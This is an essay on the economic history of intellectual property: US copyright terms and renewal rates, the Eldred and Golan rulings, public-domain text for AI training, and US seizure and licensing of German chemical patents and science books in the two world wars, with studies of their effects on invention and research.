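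The 1976 act, which took effect in 1978, made copyright in new works automatic as soon as an author wrote them down. Owners of older copyrights still had to renew them until 1992, when Congress made renewal automatic for works from 1964 onwards. A company that owns its employees' work now gets 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*.

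Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* was published as a book in 1930. Hammett was still alive in 1944, so under the 1790 act he could have kept his copyright until 1958. The 1909 act, which was in force when he published, allowed him at most 56 years, until 1986. Congress then lengthened existing copyrights in 1976 and 1998, and the book entered the public domain on 1 January 2026. The first Betty Boop cartoon and thousands of other works from 1930 did so the same day (Treisman, 2025, *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026*). Hammett died in 1961, so under today's rule for new works his novel would have stayed under copyright until the end of 2031.

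### Copyrights that nobody renewed

The copyright on *The Maltese Falcon* was unusual in lasting the full 95 years. The New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) counted 14,403 book registrations for 1930. Owners renewed 2,559 of them, or 17.8 percent. The rest lost their copyright in 1958 under the statute that also covered Hammett's novel.

People usually cite a much lower figure for this period. In a study the Copyright Office published in 1961, Barbara Ringer found that owners had renewed nearly 15 percent of the copyrights of all kinds that came due in the latest year she covered, about four times the rate in 1910. For the office's class of "books" registered in fiscal year 1932, the rate was only 7 percent.

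That class contained much more than books. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* was in the same legal class as a tobacco advertisement. Carlstone's *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932* reports that nearly 27,000 of the class's 57,065 registrations were pamphlets and leaflets, and another 10,489 were contributions to newspapers and periodicals. When Carlstone counted only actual books, the renewal rate was 26 to 33 percent.

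NYPL calculated a similar average of 25 percent for 1923 to 1963, with 162,000 renewals out of 642,000 registrations. The rate rose from about 17 percent for books of the mid-1920s to 35 percent for those of 1942, then fell. The numbers for 1953 to 1963 are partly guesswork, because the Copyright Office stopped listing books separately from pamphlets and the library assumed a rate of 27 percent.

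These rates leave out works that nobody registered. Under the 1790 and 1831 acts, an author who did not record his title got no copyright, so the share of all published writing that stayed protected must have been lower than the renewal rates suggest.

However, owners were more likely to renew books that still had readers. Carlstone reports a renewal rate of 51 percent among the books reviewed by HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities. A well-known book from the 1930s was more likely to be under copyright than the average book.

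Lapsed copyrights were also hard to use, because someone had to search decades of printed catalogues to show that no renewal existed. Two weeks before the end of 2025, HathiTrust had opened more than 20,000 items from 1930, many after its reviewers found no renewal, according to Everybody's Libraries' *The ever transforming public domain*. It could not open over 50,000 more until New Year's Day. Some of those had probably been out of copyright since 1958, but no one had checked.

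### What longer terms did for readers and authors

The effect of longer copyright terms is hard to measure in modern data because so few books are still on sale when their copyrights end. Of 10,027 books published in 1930, only 174 were in print in 2001. Li, MacGarvie and Moser therefore studied Britain's Copyright Act of 1814, whose effect on average prices came up earlier in connection with American reprints.

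Before 1814 a British book had fourteen years of copyright, and fourteen more if the author survived the first term. The 1814 act gave every book 28 years, or the rest of the author's life if that was longer. It therefore doubled the term for books whose authors had died soon after publication. Living authors gained little, because they could already get 28 years, and the average author was 42 when a book first appeared and could expect to live about 28 more. The three economists used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected (here, books by dead authors) with the change in an unaffected group. Anything that affected all book prices, such as cheaper paper or more readers, should cancel out.

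In the published version of 2018, Li and colleagues conclude that doubling the term was associated with a price increase of roughly 50 percent. *Dead Poet's Property*, an earlier draft by Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2015), put the increase at 147 percent. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, the exact figure should not carry much weight, but the direction seems solid. The draft also covers authors who had died between 14 and 28 years after publication. Their books already had 28 years of copyright and gained nothing from the act, and the prices of these books did not rise relative to those of books by living authors.

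In the economists' explanation, a publisher with more time can sell to rich buyers first and leave the cheap edition until later. Their model spreads buyers' willingness to pay evenly between 0 and 1. If printing costs nothing and the publisher values later profits as much as early ones, a publisher with one period of copyright sets his price p to maximise p(1 − p), and so charges 1/2. With two periods, he charges 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. Longer copyright raises the opening price because he can still sell to the remaining buyers later without a competitor undercutting him. This assumes that buyers don't wait for the cheap edition. If they do, the opening price rises less.

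The closest American parallel is the 1831 act, which lengthened the first term from 14 years to 28. Adding twenty years to a term of 75 is a very different change, and the modern evidence on prices is mixed. Li and colleagues cite Paul Heald's finding that bestsellers from 1923 to 1932, still under copyright in 2006, cost about the same that year as slightly older bestsellers that were out of copyright. However, the copyrighted books were less likely to be in print. A long copyright may do more to keep very old books off the market than to raise their price.

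Higher prices might be worth paying if authors earn more and write more as a result. In *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, MacGarvie and Moser (2015) collected publishers' payments for 207 works of fiction, nearly all novels, between 1800 and 1829. The median payment, adjusted for inflation, rose from about £84 before the 1814 act to £166 after it. Walter Scott, whose first novel appeared in 1814, accounted for much of the rise in the average, but the median still rose by 59 percent without his books.

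This is weaker evidence than the price study, because it compares payments before and after 1814 without a control group. The two studies are also hard to reconcile, because the price study depends on the act having changed little for living authors, yet nearly all the novelists in the payment study were alive when their publishers paid them. These novelists did gain something, since a publisher no longer risked losing a copyright after fourteen years if the author died, but that seems too small a gain to double their earnings. Publishers said that the extra years were worth little. Owen Rees of Longman, which published 133 of the 207 titles, told Parliament in 1818 that he would give up the extra fourteen years to avoid supplying eleven free copies to libraries. He was lobbying against the free copies, so he may have exaggerated. Still, a growing market for novels could explain much of the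 rise in payments.

### Eldred and Golan

The strongest economic argument for a longer term is that it encourages authors to write. That argument doesn't apply to books that already exist, but the 1998 act added twenty years to their copyrights too. As a result, no copyright in a published American book ran out for more than twenty years, until 1 January 2019. Publishers and others who relied on older works challenged the act in court. They argued that Congress could not keep extending copyrights that were about to end, because the Constitution lets it grant copyright only for "limited Times".

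The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion relied on text, history and precedent, and the history did favour Congress. The 1831 act had extended existing copyrights so that living authors got the new 28-year term, and from 1962 Congress repeatedly prolonged old copyrights while it worked on the law it passed in 1976. The majority held that the length of the term was a judgment for Congress, which the justices could not "dismiss as outside the Legislature's domain", and did not decide whether 95 years was sensible. Stephen Breyer, whose 1970 claims about British authors' American earnings were discussed earlier, was one of the two dissenters.

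*Eldred* concerned works still under copyright. In *Golan v. Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) considered whether Congress could also restore copyright in works that were in the public domain. A 1994 law had done this for foreign works that were still protected in their home countries. Each had been in the public domain in the United States because its home country had no copyright relations with the United States, because it was a sound recording from before 1972, or because its owner had missed an American formality such as notice or renewal. From 1 January 1996, each work got the rest of the term it would have had if it had never entered the public domain.

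Orchestra conductors, musicians and publishers who had been using such works sued. The Court ruled against them by six votes to two, in another opinion by Ginsburg. It held that Congress could take works out of the public domain to comply with the Berne Convention without violating the First Amendment. An owner still had to notify people already using a restored work, or file a notice with the Copyright Office, before enforcing his rights against them.

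The 1994 law partly reversed Congress's pre-1891 policy of denying copyright to foreign authors. It mainly helped owners of twentieth-century works. It did little for the authors in the earlier dispute, because works whose full term had run out, as Dickens's had long before, stayed in the public domain. The law also favored foreigners over Americans in one respect. An American who forgot to renew a 1930 novel in 1958 had lost the copyright for good, but a French novelist who made the same mistake could get it back in 1996 if the book was still protected in France.

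### Lessig on the 1976 act

Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who argued *Eldred* for the losing side, thinks the more damaging change was the 1976 act. In *Zombie Copyright*, published on the act's fiftieth anniversary, Lessig (2026) calls it "an accidental disaster for both creators and the culture they create". Before the act, owners opted into copyright by printing notices and filing renewals. Afterwards it applied by default to anything that anyone wrote down. Lessig accepts that this made sense in 1976, when copyright mostly concerned commercial publishers. Twenty years later, though, people were making copies every time they emailed a photograph or opened a web page, so the law affected nearly everyone, although Congress had never considered whether it should.

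The copyright scholar Tyler Ochoa, by contrast, regards most of the act as evolutionary, according to notes in *Commemorating 50 Years of the Copyright Act, part 2* (2026). Authors already had rights in unpublished writing under state common law, so it was no great change for federal protection to begin when they wrote something instead of when they published it.

Ochoa seems right about unpublished work, but the renewal figures support Lessig on published work. About three-quarters of the books registered between 1923 and 1963 lost their copyright after 28 years because nobody renewed it. A book written since 1978 keeps its copyright until seventy years after the author's death, without anyone having to renew it. Congress made this change in stages, and owners of many older works still had to renew until 1992. Whether the change was a disaster depends on how many people would have used the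 books that would otherwise have entered the public domain, which the figures don't measure.

### Term and the text available for AI training

AI developers train language models on very large amounts of text, much of it recent and under copyright. If developers need permission to do this, the length of copyright determines how much text they can use for free. It will matter little to them if courts decide that the training is fair use.

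If copyright lasted a flat 28 years, everything published before late 1998 would now be in the public domain. A 14-year term would move that date to late 2012 and add the first decade and a half of the popular web. Bringing back the old formalities might free even more, because few people who write forum posts or product reviews would bother to print a copyright notice or register anything. Under the present rules, American books are safely in the public domain on age alone only if they were published by the end of 1930.

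Some developers have trained models within that limit. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because American works up to that date are in the public domain, but their main aim was to study what a model could infer about a world its training text did not cover.

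To measure what Talkie lacked, Levine and colleagues trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, with the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on average, particularly on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. After seeing examples, Talkie could write a few very short programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its training cutoff. In its best result, it was shown code that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

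Part of the remaining gap comes from bad scans. In a separate experiment, the team found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent, so better transcription would help a good deal without any change in the law. The team also estimated that it could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT.

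Talkie is not entirely a product of the public domain. Some later text got past the filters, so its training data included some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. The team trained it to converse using etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but then had Anthropic's Claude grade its answers and write the other side of practice conversations. Its conversational style therefore comes partly from a modern model trained on modern text.

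A cutoff of 1930 is also stricter than the law requires. By NYPL's count, owners failed to renew the copyright on about 400,000 of the books registered between 1931 and 1963, and most of these are probably free to use. A developer who wanted them would have to check the renewal records and leave out foreign books whose copyright was restored in 1996. Developers can also use openly licensed text, which can be recent because its authors have agreed in advance to let others reuse it. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias released in 2024, combines public domain books and newspapers with openly licensed material such as open-source code and Wikipedia articles.

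## German chemical patents seized in the First World War

During and just after the First World War, the federal government seized German chemical companies' American patents, many of which had years still to run. It then sold them to an American corporation, which licensed them to American firms for a royalty. Economists have measured this case more thoroughly than the earlier ones, using American and German patent records.

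### American dependence on German dyes

By 1914 German firms dominated the trade in synthetic dyes, which chemists made from coal tar. Six of these firms made about 75 percent of the world's dyes, according to LearnChemE. The United States bought 90 percent of its dyes from Germany, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026). Moser and Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) reports that German firms also received 70 percent of American patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. These carbon-based chemicals include most modern dyes and many drugs.

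In *Aims and Purposes of the Chemical Foundation Incorporated* (1919), A. Mitchell Palmer and Francis Garvan accused the Germans of cutting prices to destroy American competitors. In one example, German exporters sold oxalic acid for 6 cents a pound in 1901, when no American firm made it, and for 4.7 cents once an American factory opened in 1903. When the factory shut for some months in 1907, the price rose to 9 cents. Palmer and Garvan had run the seizure of German property and were defending it, so their account is partisan. They also conceded that most of their examples came from outside the dye industry, which had never grown large enough in America for the Germans to need to do much to discourage it.

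The main modern history is Steen's *The American synthetic organic chemicals industry* (2014). According to O'Reilly's 2015 review of the book, the German firms' advantages included unrivalled chemical education and a habit of patenting dyes to stop others from making similar ones. American textile and paper makers were content with the German firms' strong position, because a tariff to protect American dye makers would have raised their costs.

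The British naval blockade then cut off the supply. The last German dyes arrived in March 1915. A year later, sulfur black, a common dye that had cost 20 cents a pound, was selling for up to $3. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917. The shortage also mattered militarily, because dye works used much the same materials and skills as explosives factories. For instance, a small change in the last step of making sulfur black produced the explosive picric acid.

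### From wartime licences to confiscation

In October 1917, six months after declaring war on Germany, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act. Section 10 allowed the government to grant compulsory licences, which let American companies use enemy-owned patents without the owners' consent. A company paid its royalties into the Treasury, which held them in trust, and the owner had a year after the war to sue for them. Du Pont, the Delaware explosives maker, received a licence for three German patents in January 1918. It paid $61,884.98 into the Treasury, according to the Supreme Court case *Farbwerke vormals Meister Lucius & Bruning v. Chemical Foundation, Incorporated* (1931).

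This first version of the law took away the owners' control but left them a claim to the money. It also created an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy property, and President Wilson gave the job to Palmer. In March 1918 Congress gave the Custodian the power to sell what he held, and on 4 November, a week before the armistice, it expressly allowed him to seize patents. In February and March 1919 the Custodian seized the three patents that Du Pont was using.

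The fighting had ended by then, although Congress did not declare the war over until July 1921. Palmer wanted a permanent American industry. In a 1919 article that the Saturday Evening Post quotes, he valued the dye patents mainly because the dye industry employed more highly trained scientists than any other.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, count 4,706 confiscated German-owned patents, of which American firms licensed 1,246. Moser and Voena count far fewer licensed chemical patents, 727, shared among 326 firms. The two studies presumably defined the group differently. On either count, American firms did not license most of the confiscated patents.

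### The Chemical Foundation

The Custodian did not want one American company to inherit the Germans' position. At his suggestion, members of two industry associations organised a corporation called the Chemical Foundation, according to the Othmer Library of Chemical History. It bought the patents in sales between 1919 and 1921. It had to grant non-exclusive licences on equal terms to any "bona fide American individual or corporation", and the government got its licences free. Even so, Du Pont alone took 234 licences.

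The Foundation paid about $271,000 for all the property, according to the trial court opinion on vLex, and nobody disputed in court that it was worth far more. By 1921 the Foundation owned 4,764 patents, 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights, so it had paid less than $60 a patent. It later collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, although it charged less than the market rate.

The American firms paid for the technology, unlike most reprinters of British books. But the former owners got none of the Foundation's royalties, so for them the result was much the same as free copying.

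The federal government later sued to undo the sale. It charged that people in the dye industry had schemed to get the patents and monopolise the trade, as the appeals court recounted in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925). The arrangement looked bad because Garvan, who had succeeded Palmer as Custodian, had sold the patents to the Foundation, of which he was also president.

The government lost in every court. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could take enemy property without compensating the owners. It accepted the low price because the Foundation was meant to serve the public interest, and it excused Garvan's double role because neither he nor the other officials involved had a financial stake.

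Three German companies also sued, hoping at least to recover what Du Pont owed for using their patents before the sale in April 1919. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1931, holding that the Custodian had seized the right to those royalties along with the patents. The justices declined to apply a 1928 statute that seemed to help the Germans, saying that applying it to past sales would raise the objection that it took the Foundation's property without due process. The statute did provide for returning German property that the Custodian still held, but he had already sold the patents.

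These rulings settled that the seizure was lawful in the United States. In 1917 owners had been promised that they could claim their royalties after the war, but the rulings confirmed that this promise gave them little protection once Congress had amended the act.

### What the patents left out

Firms that licensed the German patents often could not make the processes work. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, but could not make the sixty-three drugs it was supposed to sell. The German supervisors were in jail or had been deported, and "nobody knew how to run the machines", according to a history that Moser and Voena quote. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. In late 1919 American companies were making only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. German firms had sold more than 900 in the American market.

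Some patent owners, including BASF, deliberately withheld details they were supposed to disclose in return for protection. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but did not identify the catalysts or explain how to prepare them. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. During the government's suit against the Foundation, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make the gout drug cinchophen by following a seized patent. Moser and Voena take this example from Steen's *Patents, patriotism, and skilled in the art* (2001).

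Better documents would have solved only part of the problem. In 1916 Du Pont made an agreement with Herbert Levinstein, a British firm that had bought a German indigo plant confiscated in Britain. Du Pont learned the firm's secrets but still struggled with indigo for several years.

Du Pont then recruited chemists from Germany. In 1920 its representative in Switzerland hired four from Bayer at $25,000 a year each, about $450,000 today. Authorities in Cologne issued warrants for all four, charging them with breach of contract and betraying commercial secrets, according to a newspaper report headed *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*. Dutch officials seized a trunk of drawings and other documents at the border. Two chemists reached the United States by ship. American soldiers escorted the other two out of unoccupied Germany the following year, despite German police surveillance.

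One of the chemists denied bringing any papers or formulas. Du Pont said it had hired the men to interpret the seized patents, many of which, in the words of another report, *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, were so craftily written that only a German chemist could use them. The company had an interest in saying so, but the trouble at Winthrop suggests that the complaint was largely true. Bayer's grievance was separate from the patents. The Custodian had taken its American rights, but he could not release its employees from their German contracts.

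Much of the technology arrived with people who had worked with it, as with Slater's spinning machines. According to Steen's *Confiscated commerce*, German firms had already employed technical and sales staff in America for decades, and many of these employees moved to American manufacturers when the import business collapsed. American universities trained many more chemists in the 1920s, which O'Reilly credits with helping Du Pont become a serious competitor.

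### Moser and Voena on American invention

Moser and Voena used patent records to test whether the licences helped Americans to invent or only let them copy. Easy access to German dyes might have made American firms less inclined to develop their own. The US patent office divides inventions into main classes and then into narrow subclasses, such as one for a type of pigment used in coatings. Moser and Voena collected 128,953 patents from 1875 to 1939 in the 19 main classes of chemicals where American firms had taken licences. These classes contained 7,248 subclasses, and 336 of them included at least one licensed German patent. For every subclass and year, they counted the patents that went to American inventors.

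They then used difference-in-differences, the method that Li, MacGarvie and Moser applied to British book prices. In an invented example, Americans averaged 0.30 patents a year in each licensed subclass before the war and 0.65 after it, a gain of 0.35. In the other subclasses, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20. If a tariff or better universities had raised patenting everywhere by 0.20, the remaining 0.15 would be the effect of the licences.

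The estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.255 extra patents a year in each licensed subclass. This is a rise of 24 to 40 percent compared with the postwar average of 0.619 patents per subclass, though the authors summarise their results more cautiously as about 20 percent. The result had changed little since their 2009 working paper, which estimated a rise of nearly 20 percent from a slightly different sample with 699 licensed patents.

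The effect is modest in absolute terms, since an extra 0.151 patents a year is one more patent every six or seven years in each licensed subclass, or about fifty a year across all 336. The number of additional inventions was probably smaller, because the patent office often lists one patent under several subclasses. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main subclass, the rise fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They did still find a significant effect in a version of this test that used the number of licences in each subclass.

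Most firms took their licences between 1919 and 1922, but the difference first became statistically significant in patents granted in 1927 and was largest in the 1930s. Patents took about three years to issue, so the biggest increase in applications began around 1928 or 1929. This delay fits the record of green indigo and idle machines, since firms had to learn to make German products before they could improve on them. The firm-level data also suggest learning, as Du Pont's patenting rose about four times as much with each licence of its own as with each licence that another firm held. But Du Pont chose its licences, and may have picked fields where it already planned to do research.

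A delay of this length also leaves more time for other causes to have contributed. After 1933 many scientists whom the Nazis had dismissed moved to the United States, and their work may account for some of the later rise. It cannot explain the start of the rise, which came several years earlier.

### Tariffs and other explanations

Protection from imports is the main rival explanation. Congress put a tariff on dyes in 1916. From 1921 it allowed imports of synthetic chemicals only when American firms could not supply enough of them on reasonable terms, according to SOCMA's *International trade, tariffs key in forming synthetic organic chemical manufacturers in 1921*. The 1922 tariff based the duty on the American price of any competing American product. Steen explains in *A Tariff to Dye For* that the industry's trade association worked with customs officers to apply the new rules to its own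 advantage.

A tariff that encouraged American patenting equally in all subclasses would not affect Moser and Voena's comparison. They also still found an effect of the licences after allowing patenting in each of the 19 main classes to change differently from year to year. But the trade rules of 1921 and 1922 gave the most protection to products that American firms had started to make, and taking a German licence was one way to start. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the licences and the trade barriers together.

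Moser and Voena ran the same test on French inventors, who were also behind in organic chemistry but could not get the American licences. French patenting in the licensed subclasses did not rise. This is good evidence that the American increase was not caused by something that would have helped any competitor of the Germans, such as a scientific breakthrough or the temporary absence of German firms from the market. It is weaker evidence against tariffs as the cause, because they protected factories in America but not in France. The same is true of another comparison, in which American inventors gained 0.087 patents a year relative to all other non-German inventors.

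Wartime demand might also explain why American patenting rose where firms licensed German patents, since firms might have chosen licences in the fields with the worst shortages. To test this, Moser and Voena looked only at the 843 patents that mentioned indigo, which had suffered one of the worst shortages. Within this group, each additional licence was associated with a 68 percent rise in American patenting. High demand for indigo cannot easily explain why patenting rose so much more in some indigo subclasses than in others.

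Firms chose which patents to license, and this could still distort the result. Before the war, Americans had received 50 percent of the patents in the subclasses where firms later took licences, compared with 85 percent in all subclasses with confiscated patents. Firms seem to have licensed German technology where they were weakest, which would tend to make the licences look less effective than they were. To address this, Moser and Voena used the number of confiscated patents in each subclass, which American firms had not chosen, to predict the number of licences. The estimated effect of a licence was then about 0.31 patents a year, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 in the simpler regressions. This method works only if the German patents affected later American invention through the licences alone. That is doubtful, because the subclasses with the most German patents were also where the wartime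 loss of German competition mattered most.

None of these tests shows whether American firms invented more in total. If a company moved its chemists from an unlicensed field to a licensed one, the comparison would count the shift as a gain. But skills learned in one field may also have helped firms in neighbouring ones, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. Patents also do not measure output. A company could make large amounts of a German dye without inventing anything, and many patents never led to a product.

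### What happened to German invention

Drug companies often argue that compulsory licences discourage research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser looked for this effect in Germany, using 79,591 chemical patents that the German patent office issued on applications filed from 1900 to 1930. They sorted these into 212 fields, 101 of which included at least one invention whose American patent had been licensed. The table gives the average number of patents a year by German inventors in each field.

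| Fields | 1900–1918 | 1919–1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With licences (101) | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| Without licences (111) | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

The two changes differ by 5.23 patents a year, almost half the earlier average in the licensed fields. However, foreign inventors were also patenting more in some of these fields, perhaps because demand was growing or the science was advancing. After adjusting for this, Baten and colleagues estimate a gain of 2.97 patents a year, or 28 percent. German inventors therefore patented more in the fields where American firms had used their inventions.

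Some of the new patents may have been defensive and of little value. German inventors had to pay rising annual fees to keep their patents, so the three economists also made a separate count of those renewed for at least five years, which rose by 17 percent.

Azo dyes were an important exception to the averages. German patents in the field fell from about 29 a year to 24. The cause may have been excess capacity left by the war and weak demand after it, which would also mean that the overall estimate is too low. Even so, the decline fits poorly with the general result, because azo dyes had the most licensed patents of any field.

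An earlier draft of the study, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation?*, estimated a larger effect than the 2015 paper. The published article, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017), reports a result for firms.

| Version | What it measured | Rise in patenting |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation?* | German inventors, by field | 38% |
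| Baten and colleagues, 2015 | German inventors, by field | 28% |
| Baten and colleagues, 2015 | German firms with licensed patents | 91%, or 35% with data only to 1924 |
| Baten and colleagues, 2017 | German firms with licensed patents | 30% |

The 91 percent figure depends on including the years after the largest German chemical companies merged as IG Farben. To include those years, the economists had to divide IG Farben's patents among its former members according to their prewar shares. The published 30 percent is probably the better guide, and it is close to the 2015 estimate whose data ended before the merger. Patenting rose in all versions of the estimate.

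Baten and colleagues attribute the rise to competition. A firm that dominates a field has limited reason to develop a new product, because the product would partly replace profits the firm already earns. If competitors appear, the firm may have to invent to stay ahead. The average number of active German firms without licensed patents rose from 2.29 to 3.90 in the licensed fields and from 1.22 to 1.50 elsewhere. Firms new to a licensed field produced 39 percent of the German patents there after 1918. Even Degussa, one of the companies that lost in the Supreme Court in 1931, obtained 50 patents in licensed fields where it had not patented before.

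The evidence that new firms entered is fairly strong, but it does not show why they did. A licence allowed an American company to use an invention in the United States but gave newcomers in Germany no rights. Baten and colleagues also report that patenting rose most in fields that a few firms had dominated, as their explanation predicts, but those estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. *Competition and Innovation* (2022), a study of the Allies' breakup of IG Farben in 1952, provides some support. It found that patenting rose strongly where the breakup reduced concentration. German firms unrelated to IG Farben accounted for most of that increase, so the study is better evidence for the effect of new competitors than for the idea that dominant firms respond by inventing more.

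The German companies were harmed despite the increase in patents. They had lost royalties, factories and brands, and a firm may do more research because it has lost the income from its old inventions. O'Reilly writes that within a decade the Germans had recovered everything they lost in 1918, but Moser and Voena's figures suggest a more limited recovery. In the licensed subclasses, German inventors received 103 American patents in 1911, 2 in 1919, and 103 again in 1930. Their share of all patents in those subclasses fell from 67 percent in 1911 to 37 percent in 1930, because other inventors, including Americans, were patenting more. Bayer's seized assets, including the aspirin patent, had gone to another business, and Bayer did not buy back the North American part of that business until 1994.

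Baten and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on companies seeing the seizure as a one-off event caused by war. If firms expected governments to keep taking their patents, they might spend less on research. The American government took German technology again, along with German books, during and after the Second World War.

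## German books and industrial research taken in the Second World War

In July 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the Alien Property Custodian, the office that had seized German chemical patents in the previous war, to take over enemy-owned copyrights. American publishers could then reprint German science books under government licence. Once Allied troops reached Germany, the government also sent engineers and scientists to copy factory records and recruited some of the researchers. Economists have measured how the reprinted books affected American science, but historians still disagree about what the factory records were worth.

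### The Book Republication Program

In 1939 the United States spent $1.5 million on foreign books and journals, most of them by German scientists. After the war began in Europe, American libraries kept buying German books through Switzerland and other neutral countries, but by the middle of 1941 the State Department had forbidden payments to Germany. German owners held valid American copyrights on the books. A group of librarians and professors urged the Alien Property Custodian to seize these rights and have the books reprinted, partly so that less money would reach the Nazi government.

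The Custodian had seized the rights to more than 100,000 books by 1944, according to *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2016), an early draft of the main study of the programme. Publishers bid for licences to print exact copies, and one firm, J. W. Edwards, licensed 650 titles. Print runs were small, usually 200 to 500 copies. Most books needed no translation because most American scientists could read German. The publishers paid royalties, which the government collected for the benefit of the German owners. Congress had made a similar promise to patent owners in 1917, but it proved to be worth little.

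The 334 reprinted books in chemistry and mathematics had sold for an average of about $41, and their prices fell by an average of 25 percent. Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, a standard multivolume reference, fell from $2,000 to $400, and Edwards sold more than 600 sets. The economists credit competition for the lower prices. A licence ran out after six months, so a publisher who charged too much might soon face a competitor. Reprinters also saved the cost of editing and typesetting, which may explain part of the fall.

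### How the cheaper books affected research

In a later version of *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018), Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser counted how often new articles and books cited 283 of the reprinted titles between 1920 and 1970. Before the programme, English-language authors cited the average book 0.26 times a year, and authors writing in other languages cited it 0.30 times. Afterwards, the English-language figure rose to 0.57, while the figure for other languages rose to only 0.39.

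American science grew quickly after the war, so English-language citations to almost any good book might have risen anyway. Biasi and Moser therefore used Swiss books as a control group. Swiss chemists and mathematicians also wrote mainly in German, but Switzerland was neutral, so the Custodian could not license their books. The economists matched 214 reprinted books with 39 Swiss ones by field and earlier citations. For the reprinted books, annual citations by English-language authors rose by 0.317 more than citations by other authors. For the Swiss books, this gap was 0.115. The economists' preferred estimate of the programme's effect is the difference between the two numbers, 0.202.

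| Comparison | Extra English-language citations per book per year | Rise over the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Reprinted books: English-language authors against others | 0.211 | 80% |
| English-language authors: reprinted books against Swiss books | 0.386 | 136% |
| Both comparisons combined | 0.202 | 67% |

The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports the same 67 percent rise for the journal version. The rise amounts to one more citation every five years, which is large in percentage terms because scientists seldom cited the average book.

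Lower prices seem to have been the main reason citations rose. Each 10 percent cut in a book's price was associated with about 0.12 more English-language citations a year, and books whose prices had not fallen showed no clear gain. By 1956 the reprinted books had reached libraries at Ohio State, Oregon and Virginia, among others, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and the John Crerar Library in Chicago. Of 218 American libraries, 90 held Beilstein. Citations rose most among scientists within 25 miles of a library that had the book. Biasi and Moser (2021) conclude in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* that lower costs especially helped scientists at less affluent institutions.

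The number of new doctorates in mathematics also grew faster at universities near the books. This is weaker evidence than the citations, since an expanding university would probably have bought more books and trained more mathematicians anyway. However, before the programme, the number of doctorates had followed similar trends at these universities and the others.

The most serious objection to the study is that publishers chose which books to reprint. An editor picked titles for Edwards, presumably ones he expected Americans to want. Comparing citations to the same book in different languages controls for the book's quality, but not for the possibility that its subject was about to become popular in America. The programme would probably have increased citations less for a book chosen at random.

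Other causes could also have contributed, because most of the effect came after 1950, long after the first licences had run out. When Biasi and Moser ended the Swiss comparison at 1950, the gain was only 0.108 citations a year and barely significant. Lending records at Stanford fit this delay, since first loans of the reprinted books peaked around 1955. The longer the delay, the more the postwar growth of American universities could have influenced the result.

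German mathematicians and chemists who had fled to America might also have promoted the books they knew. To test this, the economists left out citations to émigrés' books, and then citations by the émigrés' colleagues and students, but the results hardly changed.

Much of the gain was in mathematics. The increase for chemistry was small and not statistically significant in the simplest comparison, although chemistry books whose prices fell further gained more. The economists suggest that a mathematician can use a new book with little more than pen and paper, while a chemist also needs a laboratory.

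The study may also combine the effect of a lower price with the effect of the book being available at all. Americans could no longer pay German publishers, so for some libraries a reprint may have been the only copy available. Because these books already existed, the programme provides little evidence on whether weaker copyright would discourage people from writing new ones.

### Investigators in German factories

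The Custodian could license German books and American patents, but German companies kept many of their processes secret. The occupation made it possible to investigate them. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) describes a tangle of American and British agencies that competed to do so. A committee in Washington asked companies and trade associations what they wanted to know, then recruited specialists from industry for trips of two to three months. From mid-1945, the Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT) tried to coordinate the work in Germany.

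Each investigator received a uniform and a nominal rank equivalent to colonel. He could question managers and technicians, copy any document, and mark machines for seizure as reparations. Most of the Germans cooperated, but some scientists who refused went to jail.

The programme began in late 1944 as a way to shorten the war with Japan. According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks of John Gimbel's *Science, Technology, and Reparations* (1990), the programme soon expanded to almost any industry where Germans had expertise, including tape recorders, colour film, textiles and dyes. Gimbel's book revived interest in the subject.

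In August 1945 President Truman ordered the Commerce Department to publish what the teams found. The department sold the reports to anyone, including the Soviet Union, so in principle no American company got an exclusive advantage. But Gimbel found that many investigators took the information straight back to their own firms. Some never wrote a report, and others wrote summaries too short to be useful.

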